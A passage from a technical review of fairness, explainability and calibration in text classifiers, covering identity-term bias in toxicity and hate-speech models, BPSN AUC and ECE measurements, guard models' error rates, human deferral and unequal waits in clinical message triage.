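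It doesn't cover the invented forum either, because A and B write equal numbers of toxic comments, so neither group is disadvantaged in the required sense. But the forum's classifier has a similar problem. Its word list doesn't capture whether swearing is friendly, so knowing the writer's group would improve the predictions.

### Rubrics as protection against biased labels

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the simple model with applicants' true values. In practice, classifiers learn from labels people assigned. If those labels are biased, leaving information out can help the disadvantaged group. Isley, Gaebler and Goel show this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy.

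Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct and then added a bias of known size. They raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained models on the biased scores and checked the predictions against the original scores.

To measure a model's bias, they had language models rewrite each application in a male and a female version, with different names, pronouns and similar cues. The bias is the average difference between the predictions for the two versions. For a model that learns the biased scores perfectly,

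bias = bias with unbiased labels + 2b × s

where s is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is male. A model can therefore reproduce this kind of label bias only to the extent that its features reveal gender.

Opaque text embeddings revealed applicants' gender almost perfectly, with s at 0.91. With unbiased labels, the embedding model favoured women by 0.64 points. At b = 2.5, the formula therefore gives a bias of −0.64 + 5 × 0.91 = 3.9 points in favour of men. At that level of bias, the model admitted almost no women when it selected the top 20% of applicants.

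Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with a rubric. They and admissions staff wrote 396 readable measures of things like coursework, work experience and the content of recommendation letters, and GPT-5 models scored every application on them. Given one random male and one random female applicant, a model using the rubric scores identified which was which 62% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a model using the embeddings. Deleting names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender before computing the embeddings lowered the 99.6% only to 81%.

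The model trained on the rubric had almost no gender bias at any value of b. It also admitted the classes with the most even gender balance and the highest original scores. A model trained on both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately but the original scores less accurately, so the extra information mainly helped it learn the bias.

This is good evidence that readable features can reduce group bias, but the experimental conditions favoured them. Staff from the programme that produced the original scores helped to write the rubric, so it probably contained most of what determined those scores. The researchers also chose a bias that depended only on gender, which the rubric barely recorded. When they instead simulated a bias in favour of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the rubric model still admitted more balanced classes than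 the embedding model. However, the quality of its classes declined as the bias grew, because the rubric included the favoured subjects.

Many of the admissions measures were fairly objective, and their values should not change with an applicant's gender. In content moderation, a feature such as "expresses anger" would not give the same protection against labels biased by dialect, because Törnberg found that language models' answers change with dialect. A moderation rubric would have to avoid such features or measure them in a way that does not depend on dialect.

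### Explanations of hate-speech classifiers

Many classifiers have no readable features, but researchers can still explain a prediction by scoring how much each word contributed to it. One method, occlusion, removes a word and measures how the prediction changes. If a classifier gives "My Muslim neighbours are so loud" a 70% probability of being toxic, but only 45% without "Muslim", that word contributed 25 percentage points. A large contribution from an identity word seems like a sign of bias.

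*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how useful such explanations are in hate-speech detection. The researchers trained two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise toxic comments and prompted three language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, to do the same. The comments came from two public collections and mentioned a race, gender or religion. The researchers left out comments with slurs, since a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic.

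They compared 16 variants of 11 explanation methods. Besides occlusion, these included methods based on attention (how strongly the model links words to one another) and on gradients (how sensitive the answer is to small changes in a word's internal representation). For each comment, they measured the model's reliance on group identity as the largest contribution, positive or negative, of any identity word.

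They also measured fairness in two ways. Individual unfairness is how much the probability of the model's answer changes when the comment names a different group. For group fairness, they compared accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates, and for each, added up the groups' distances from the group average. For example, if two groups have false positive rates of 5% and 30%, the average is 17.5% and the disparity is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 points.

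Fairness measures can move in opposite directions. One standard remedy adds copies of the training comments with the group mentioned swapped for another. With BERT and comments about race, this reduced individual unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the disparity in false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points and the disparity in false negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5. None of the standard remedies that Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tried improved every measure.

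The best explanation methods were good at identifying individual predictions that depended on the group. The researchers ranked 4,000 of Qwen3 4B's predictions about race-related comments by a gradient-based reliance score. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the top half of the ranking, compared with 0.09 points in the bottom half.

Asking a language model to spot the bias worked much less well. Qwen3 4B called only 86 of the 4,000 predictions biased, and a swap affected those less than the others. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, selected 399 predictions, which a swap changed by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the rest.

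The success of occlusion is partly expected, because removing an identity word is similar to replacing it. An operator with a list of identity words could also swap the groups directly and measure the change. Neither approach would detect bias against a dialect in a comment that contains no identity words. Individual unfairness also differs from a gap in error rates, so these results do not show that explanations can be used to find the groups whose harmless comments a classifier flags most often.

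Explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. For each model type, the researchers compared the original model with versions produced by methods meant to make it fairer. They used the explanations to rank the versions by average reliance on identity words in one set of comments, then checked whether the ranking predicted individual unfairness in another set. Some explanation methods did well in some cases, but none consistently matched simply measuring individual unfairness in the first set. For the language models, that measurement ranked the versions perfectly.

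Nothing predicted the group disparities better than chance. Even measuring the disparities directly in the first set did not predict them, possibly because that set had only 200 to 500 comments, too few to estimate each group's error rates precisely.

Explanations can reveal biased predictions and still fail to identify the fairest model, because finding biased predictions means comparing comments within one model, while choosing a model means comparing scores across models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that the attempts to reduce bias changed how the scores behave. For example, suppose that swapping the group changes model 1's probabilities by twice the reliance score and model 2's by ten times the score. Within each model, the comments with the highest scores are also the most affected by a swap. But if the average score is 0.02 in model 1 and 0.01 in model 2, model 2 appears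 fairer, although a swap changes its probabilities by 0.10 on average and model 1's by only 0.04.

**Training a fairer model.** Explanations were useful again during training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on identity words:

total loss = classification loss + α × average reliance on identity words

A larger α penalizes the model more for relying on those words. Training with this penalty consistently reduced the disparity in false negative rates for race, gender and religion. It also reduced the disparity in accuracy for gender and individual unfairness for race. Most methods achieved this with little or no loss of accuracy.

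Besides using explanations, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues measured both accuracy and fairness on separate comments to choose α. They think this is why their results were better than those of a 2020 study by Dimanov and colleagues, which chose α by accuracy alone. A developer who trained with the penalty but never measured fairness might not get the same benefit.

Training a model to have low reliance scores could make the scores useless for later checks. This happened to some extent with attention-based explanations, especially in models trained with an attention-based penalty, but occlusion and most of the gradient-based methods that had worked before still identified biased predictions. In general, developers can train a model so that its explanations show little sign of bias while its predictions remain biased.

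### Good explanations in unfair models

An explanation can also be called good if it points to the words a person would consider relevant. HateXplain is a dataset in which annotators highlighted the words behind their labels. The 2021 work on HateXplain used these highlights to try to make models more accurate and fairer. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) reports that this work evaluated both the models' explanations and the differences in performance between the communities that hate speech targets.

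Brandl and colleagues asked more directly whether improving fairness also improves explanations, and whether improving explanations also improves fairness. They used 10,000 short biographies and 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Models had to predict which of five medical professions each biography described, and which article a state had violated in each court case. The study compared men with women in the biographies, and Eastern European states with the others in the court cases. Some models used methods meant to increase fairness. Others selected a small part of the text and based their prediction on that part alone, so their explanations showed exactly which text they had used.

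Better explanations did not reliably come with smaller gaps between groups, or vice versa. On the court cases, one of the models that selected passages recovered 57% of the reference passages, compared with 49% for an ordinary model, but the performance gap between the two groups of states increased from 0.2 to 0.6 points. On the biographies, the fairest method reduced the gap between men and women from 2 points to 1, but its explanations matched the words people had chosen slightly less well than the ordinary model's did.

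These differences are small. Each result is an average over three training runs, and people had marked the relevant words in only 100 biographies. The study found no evidence that better explanations come with greater fairness, but it could easily have missed a modest link.

The biographies also show that hiding a sensitive attribute can widen or narrow the performance gap between groups, and that it helps most when a model would otherwise use the attribute as a shortcut. Brandl and colleagues replaced names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones. A second classifier then guessed gender correctly from the model 65% of the time, down from 93%, but the performance gap between men and women grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points. The same method worked very well on an artificial training set in which all nurses were women and all surgeons were men. The model trained on neutral texts performed almost equally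 well for men and women, while the other models they tested never correctly identified a male nurse.

Explanations can be more useful for one group than for another. On the invented forum, every flag comes with the same reason, but flags on B's comments are correct only half as often as flags on A's, so the reason is a worse guide for moderators reviewing B's comments. In the hate-speech study, even the best explanation methods sometimes had no statistically significant link with individual unfairness for one combination of group and predicted label.

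Access to explanations can also be unequal. An operator might use named features for English comments and an opaque model for languages where those features work poorly. People who comment in English would then learn which property of their comment led to its removal, while other users would learn only that theirs was removed.

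## Error rates and confidence in moderation classifiers

Treating the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity is one of the best-documented faults of moderation classifiers. Most of these classifiers have no readable features.

### How a group's name becomes a sign of toxicity

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this problem to the training data. The study, from Perspective's developer Jigsaw, used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in the study's test set, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic. A classifier with no other information about a comment would therefore raise its estimated probability of toxicity from about 10% to 58% if the comment contained the word.

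A model that reads whole sentences could learn that "I am a gay man" is harmless, but it needs enough harmless examples. Data collection methods can make such examples scarce. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) note in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets. To avoid reading thousands of harmless tweets, many researchers search for keywords and topics that attract abuse, which can create links between words and toxicity in the data that don't exist on the platform as a whole.

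Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing passages with words that appeared too often in toxic comments. They also matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences that combined about 50 identity words with harmless and toxic phrases. The differences in false positive rate between words shrank by 29% in total. Adding 4,620 random passages instead increased the differences by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of examples rather than the extra data. The classifier still ranked ordinary comments about as well as before.

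### BPSN AUC

False positive rates depend on the threshold, and operators choose different ones. Jigsaw's researchers therefore wanted a measure of bias that needs no threshold. Their first attempt, called pinned AUC, could obscure bias when groups had different shares of toxic comments, according to *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019). Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, replaced it with several measures, including BPSN AUC. The letters stand for "background positive, subgroup negative":

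BPSN AUC = P(a toxic comment that does not mention the group scores higher than a harmless comment that does)

For example, suppose a classifier gives three harmless comments about Muslims scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and two toxic comments about other subjects scores of 0.6 and 0.9. Pairing each harmless comment with each toxic one gives six pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in five of them, so the BPSN AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random scores get 0.5. A related measure, BNSP AUC, compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that do not. A low value suggests that the classifier may miss attacks on the group.

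On the artificial sentences, the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" and 0.57 for "gay". The 0.43 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without the word. A later version, trained with the remedy from Dixon and colleagues, reached 0.91 and 0.84. A test restricted to sentences containing "homosexual" would have missed the original problem, because the first version separated toxic from harmless sentences within that group almost perfectly (AUC 0.98).

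Borkan and colleagues also released Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million real comments. In this dataset, 8% of comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality. Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the artificial sentences. The later version was better than the earlier one on short comments, but the difference was much smaller across comments of all lengths. It did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

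BPSN AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every harmless comment about a group scored 0.85 and every toxic comment scored 0.95, the BPSN AUC would be 1, but an operator with a threshold of 0.8 would flag all the harmless comments. BPSN AUC also doesn't measure calibration, since squaring every score would leave the AUC unchanged. Borkan and colleagues measured neither calibration nor agreement between annotators.

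### Ranking and calibration in the same classifier

Surana measured ranking and calibration by group for DistilBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier on 160,000 Civil Comments and tested on 20,000 others. Of the test comments, 18,217 mention no group and serve as the background. Each of the eight groups has between 83 and 566 comments that mention it. These counts add up to 20,644, so some comments must appear in more than one group, despite Surana's rule of assigning each comment to the first group it mentions.

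Surana compared three ways of training the classifier. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all comments. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare combinations of group and label, such as toxic comments about Jewish people. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training to give more weight to the combinations on which the classifier currently does worst.

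The ordinary classifier looks very good overall. It makes errors on 5.35% of comments, and its ECE is 0.013. The results by group are worse. In the table, the ECE gap is the group's ECE minus that of the background:

| Group mentioned | Comments | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | ECE gap, ordinary | ECE gap, reweighted | ECE gap, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
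| Black | 146 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.061 | 0.092 | −0.014 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.032 | 0.049 | −0.008 |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.033 | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Female | 566 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

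The largest gap in total errors was for comments mentioning white people, where the ordinary classifier's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher than on the background. This figure combines false positives and false negatives, so it depends on how many of the comments are toxic. Surana's percentages imply that about 34% of the comments mentioning white people were toxic. A classifier that flagged 2% of harmless comments and missed 40% of toxic ones in every group would misclassify 5% of comments in a group where 8% are toxic, and 15% in a group where 34% are. About half of the gap could therefore arise without any difference in false positive or false negative rates. The low BPSN AUC of 0.780 is better evidence of bias because it doesn't depend on the share of toxic comments.

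Reweighting improved the ranking for all eight groups but widened every calibration gap, roughly tripling the gaps for comments mentioning white and Black people. It also made toxic comments about these groups rank lower. For comments mentioning white people, the BNSP AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.830.

Group DRO nearly eliminated the calibration gaps by making calibration worse everywhere. The background's ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.118, and the groups' ECEs ended up close to that. Someone who compared only the gaps between groups would consider this classifier the fairest of the three, even though its scores are the least reliable overall.

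Both alternatives also made some mistakes with much greater confidence. The ordinary classifier gave none of the harmless comments mentioning white people a score above 0.99. After reweighting, 3.8% of them (only about seven comments) scored that high, even though their average score fell from 0.21 to 0.13. For example, the score for "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A platform that automatically removes everything above 0.99 would have removed these seven or so comments.

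Surana also tried a separate threshold for each group. The error gap for comments mentioning white people fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for comments mentioning Muslims widened from 9.3 to 11.2. When Surana tested the ordinary classifier on HateXplain's social media posts, its AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, so its ranking was barely better than random. The study did not measure interpretability or agreement between annotators.

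### Calibration error in small samples

Some of the ordinary classifier's calibration gaps may come from the small number of comments in each group. ECE adds up absolute differences, so chance deviations in one bin cannot cancel those in another. If a perfectly calibrated classifier scores four comments in a bin at 0.5, the share that are toxic will differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.19 by chance alone. With 100 comments in the bin, the average difference is 0.04. Surana used 15 bins, so the 83 comments mentioning Jewish people averaged fewer than six per bin, compared with more than 1,200 for the background.

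If chance were the only cause, ECE would be roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comments. Surana's results come fairly close to this pattern. The ordinary classifier's ECE ranges from 0.010 for the background to 0.144 for comments mentioning Jewish people, but multiplying each ECE by the square root of the number of comments gives values between 0.9 and 1.5 for all eight groups and the background. Group size alone could therefore account for much of the difference, though the comparison is rough because chance deviations also depend on how the scores are spread out.

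Surana's 95% confidence intervals for these gaps all exclude zero, but they don't rule out this explanation. Surana calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the same comments, with repeats. The new samples contain the original chance deviations and add more, which tends to raise ECE further. In all eight groups, the reported gap is in the lower half of its interval, as we would expect if resampling raised ECE.

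Other studies found that small samples inflated ECE fairly modestly. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets from a dataset of 771 sentences and measured an average ECE of 0.240 with 500 sentences and 0.263 with 50. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) found that the bias in several calibration measures, including a 15-bin ECE, was close to zero with 500 samples. However, chance inflates ECE most when a classifier is well calibrated. If every bin is off by 0.25, chance makes some gaps larger and others smaller, and the average changes little. The error in *The Confidence Trap* was already large, so the small increase there doesn't show that the increase in Surana's study was small too.

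The number of bins also affects the ECE estimate. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the least biased estimate uses more bins as the sample size grows, so 15 bins may be too many for 83 comments. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that ECE makes it hard to compare models tested on datasets of different sizes.

A simulation could separate chance from real miscalibration. For each group, an evaluator would keep the classifier's scores but replace the labels with random ones, so that a comment scored 0.3 is labelled toxic 30% of the time. The classifier would then be perfectly calibrated, and the average ECE over many repetitions would show how much error chance alone produces. If that average were about 0.10 for comments mentioning Jewish people, chance would account for most of the 0.144.

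Surana's yes-or-no labels could add another distortion, because ECE is misleading when raters disagree. If raters disagree more about comments about groups than about other comments, ECE on those comments will be higher for this reason too.

However, both classifiers were tested on the same comments, so small samples cannot explain the effect of reweighting. For comments mentioning white people, the ECE gap was 0.077 with the ordinary classifier and 0.232 with the reweighted one. The evidence that a method meant to improve ranking can damage calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence that the ordinary classifier was badly calibrated for every group.

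### Language models as moderators

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested language models on about 1,400 English texts from seven collections, roughly half of them harmful. The models differ greatly in the kind of error they make:

| Model | False positive rate | False negative rate | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.169 | 0.037 |
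| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

OLMo ties for the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) before scaling, but it misses more than half of the harmful texts. A platform that chose a model by calibration alone could pick OLMo.

The best model depends on how common harmful texts are and how bad it is to miss one. If 5% of texts are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, OLMo's average penalty per text is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.12, compared with 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. If missing a harmful text is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, OLMo's penalty rises to 0.36 and Qwen2.5-32B's to 0.22.

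Some of these error patterns come from the prompt. The models answered (A) to flag a text and (B) to leave it alone. Hu swapped the two letters for four of the models on three of the collections, and in 4 of the 12 cases the model's more common type of error changed. On a collection of moral judgements, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions and flagging 3% of the acceptable ones to missing 2% and flagging 73%. Rewording the instructions while keeping the letters changed the more common type of error in only one case. An operator who changes the answer format would therefore need to measure the error rates again.

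The collection most relevant to identity-term bias is ToxiGen, which consists of statements about groups. Llama flagged 94% of ToxiGen's harmless statements and Mistral 61%, both well above their averages. One statement they flagged was about the relief of coming out to one's parents. OLMo flagged only 1% of the harmless statements but missed 72% of the harmful ones, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". Hu did not break down the results by dialect or by the group mentioned, so the results don't show which groups these errors affect most.

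Hu checked agreement on the labels rather than on features. Two language models relabelled 150 texts, and their kappas with the original labels were 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 texts from the Aegis collection, the kappas were only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models' kappa with each other was 0.91. The models may interpret those texts in a similar way that differs from the original labels.

### Temperature scaling

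All six models were overconfident. For example, Llama was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful texts, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, but its ECE on harmless texts was 0.73 because it flagged most of them as harmful with high confidence.

Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing each score's log-odds by a temperature T:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(s / (1 − s)) and s is the old score

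Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds by a temperature T, so a T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. For example, a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by T = 6 gives 0.49, which corresponds to a score of 0.62. Hu fitted T for each model on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

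Scaling did not change any decision, because the models flag texts that score above 0.5 and scaling does not move any score across that threshold. It also preserves the texts' ranking by score. With any other threshold, decisions can change. A platform that kept the Coral Project's default threshold of 0.8 would flag the text in the example before scaling but not afterwards. An operator who rescales the scores may therefore have to adjust the threshold.

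Hu's temperatures also suit a balanced collection, so on a platform where 8% of texts are harmful, the scaled scores would generally still be too high. The operator would also need to correct them for the base rate.

In Surana's study, temperature scaling changed nothing, because the best temperature for all three classifiers was 1.0. A single temperature applies the same correction to every comment with the same score, so it cannot raise scores for one group while lowering them for another. Hu's models were all overconfident, an error that scaling can reduce. It is not known whether scaling also improved their calibration for texts about each group.

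### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to flag unsafe prompts, replies or posts. Hu found that four of them had false positive rates of 4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. Their expected calibration errors were also lower, at 0.08 to 0.18 compared with an average of 0.21. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful content and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses were texts it was never meant to catch. The other two, WildGuard and Aegis, did better, but their training data overlapped with some of the test collections.

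Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 12 existing guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven English test collections. Their ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many flags are correct across all thresholds. The last column uses harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito:

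| Guard model | Ranking score (maximum 100) | Average ECE | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 0.138 | 20% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 0.109 | 23% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 0.088 | 12% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6 | 0.118 | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 0.127 | 7% |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but came eighth of 13 in calibration. WildGuard came third, but its ECE ranged from 0.02 on one collection to 0.24 on the harmless prompts with alarming words. A guard's average ECE is therefore a poor guide to how far an operator can trust its scores on a particular kind of text.

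Most guard models read a conversation and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues argue that this makes them more likely to rely on a few alarming words, much as toxicity classifiers rely on identity words. LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text and compares how well it can reconstruct them when the text is labelled safe and when it is labelled unsafe. This takes more computation because it scores several masked versions of the text under both labels. LLaDA-Guard had the best average calibration in a comparison run by its developers, though an independent test would be stronger evidence.

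A guard model's verdict on a reply can depend on the prompt that came before it. In one test, the same harmless reply followed either a safe prompt or an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of replies that Qwen3Guard flagged by 42 percentage points and WildGuard's by 31, but LLaDA-Guard's by only 6. A guard could therefore block a harmless answer, such as a refusal, because the user asked a dangerous question.

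LLaDA-Guard can also identify which words contributed most to a flag. Lek and colleagues tested this form of interpretability by replacing those words and checking whether another guard then classified the prompt as safe. They did not measure agreement between annotators or compare groups, dialects or languages.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Platforms can let a classifier decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to human moderators. This works well only if the classifier's mistakes are among the cases it is least sure about.

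Most of the errors made by Surana's ordinary classifier were in low-confidence predictions. When it deferred the 30% of comments it was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error gaps for comments mentioning men and women almost disappeared. For comments mentioning white people, however, the gap fell only from 19.9 to 11.4 percentage points, because the classifier made many of those errors with high confidence. Human review therefore helps least where the classifier is confidently wrong, and people whose harmless comments are removed with high confidence still have to appeal.

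Deferral failed for the classifier trained with Group DRO, because its error rate on the remaining comments rose as it deferred more. An operator who adopted Group DRO to equalise calibration would have made human review much less useful.

Among Hu's language models, sending people the half of the texts with the lowest model confidence reduced Gemma's error rate on the rest from 17% to 8%, but OLMo's only from 32% to 25%. Temperature scaling would not change these results, because it keeps the texts in the same order of confidence. It could change how many texts people review if the operator sends them every text below a fixed confidence, since scaling lowers the confidence of overconfident models.

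The order of review can also create unfairness. Dixon and colleagues describe a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. If a classifier gives higher scores to comments containing "gay", moderators will publish the harmless ones sooner, and other comments will wait longer. The same bias can hurt people who mention a group on one site and favour them on another.

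### Dialect and deployed services

Dialect, like identity words, can cause unequal errors. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested how dialect affects the text filters that screen prompts for image generators. To check whether the filters simply do badly on any unusual text, the study compared dialect versions of each prompt with versions containing a similar amount of typos. Dialect grammar changed the detection and false positive rates substantially, while typos barely changed them. Indian English was an exception, with results close to those for typos. The filters' problem is therefore with particular dialects rather than with nonstandard English in general. The effect could be larger or smaller in moderation, because social media posts differ from image prompts.

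*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, which were Jigsaw's Perspective and those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The providers do not let outsiders inspect their models, so the researchers sent the services about five million queries based on four datasets and analysed the answers.

The services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate speech, slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. All five also missed too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Implicit hate speech attacks a group without using slurs or explicitly naming the group. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

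Both kinds of error could occur because the classifier relies on identity words. It may flag a harmless post that names a group and miss a hateful post written in coded language. Members of the same group can then have their own posts removed while attacks on them stay up. Raising the removal threshold would reduce wrongful removals but leave more attacks up.

An audit's findings also depend on its test texts. Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier test, HateCheck, in which Perspective had trouble with reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech but showed no systematic bias against particular groups. HateCheck did not include implicit hate speech or dialects.

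Outsiders can learn something about a service's decisions by measuring how much it relies on identity words. But this does not test interpretability in Wang, Xu and Yang's sense, because the services do not provide feature definitions that annotators could apply. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers disclose more about their services' limitations and give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

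## Text classifiers that decide who is seen first

Unlike a platform, which can leave up any number of harmless comments, a clinic can answer only so many messages a day, so a patient's wait in triage also depends on other patients' scores. If a classifier scores a group too low, that group waits longer, even if the clinic turns nobody away.

### A hundred messages and twenty places

Suppose 100 patients write to a clinic that can answer 20 messages a day. Groups A and B each send 50 messages, of which 14 are urgent. The clinic answers them in order of score, and the scores are correct for A but too low for B:

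| Messages in each group | Urgent | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If B's scores were correct too, the clinic would answer ten messages from each group on the first day, including seven urgent ones from each. With the scores in the table, it answers 15 from A and 5 from B. On average, these include nine urgent messages from A and four from B. The total falls only from 14 to 13, so a manager who counted the urgent messages answered each day would hardly notice the difference.

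If no new messages arrive, the clinic reaches everyone within five days. On average, it answers A's urgent messages on day 1.6 and B's on day 2.3, compared with day 1.9 for both groups if all the scores were correct. If new messages arrive every day, the lowest-ranked ones could wait much longer. Gatto and colleagues suggest that a real system might also factor in how long a message has waited, since some healthcare systems require an answer within 72 hours.

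The clinic in this example sets no threshold, so the cut-off is the twentieth message's score, which is 0.40 on this day and could be higher on a busier one. The harm from a scoring error therefore depends on how many other messages have similar scores. If B's second row scored 0.45 instead of 0.35, each group would get ten places, although all of B's scores would still be too low. If the classifier scored both groups too low by the same proportion, the order would not change.

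A feature that is easy to interpret can cause this kind of error, as the word list did on the invented forum. For example, a classifier that looks for the words "chest pain" would score group B's messages too low if its members more often write "tightness".

### Choosing what to predict

The example assumes that someone knows which messages are urgent. In practice, a classifier learns from a target label that stands in for need. If the label measures need differently in different groups, even a classifier that predicts the label perfectly will be unfair.

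The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited in 2019. It used health records, not free text, to select patients for extra care. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the audit covered 49,618 primary care patients, 6,079 of them Black. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients.

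Yet the cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites the finding that a better measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The audit covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

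Tests of calibration and equal error rates can miss this problem because they treat the target label as the truth. Suppose the same illness leads to $10,000 of spending a year in group A and $7,000 in group B, and an algorithm predicts both figures perfectly. If the cut-off for extra care is $8,000, only the patients in A qualify. Clearer features would not help, because a feature such as "was in hospital last year" is already clear and does not restate the cost. The remedy is to compare the target with other measures of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three.

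Text triage can have the same problem. For real patient messages, Gatto and colleagues had a language model infer the urgency from the clinician's reply. A message got the most urgent label if the clinician sent the patient to the emergency department, and a low one if the clinician suggested self-care. If clinicians take one group's symptoms less seriously, the labels will understate how urgent that group's messages are. Human triage gives some reason to worry about this. At the hospital studied in *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language*, Black and Hispanic patients and those who preferred a language other than English waited longer to see a physician.

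### Case notes from homelessness services

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on the records of a charity that helps people living on the streets. The models predicted the best housing outcome each of 471 clients would reach by 2021, ranging from remaining on the streets to permanent supportive housing. They based each prediction on a description of the client's record, sometimes with a summary of the outreach workers' notes.

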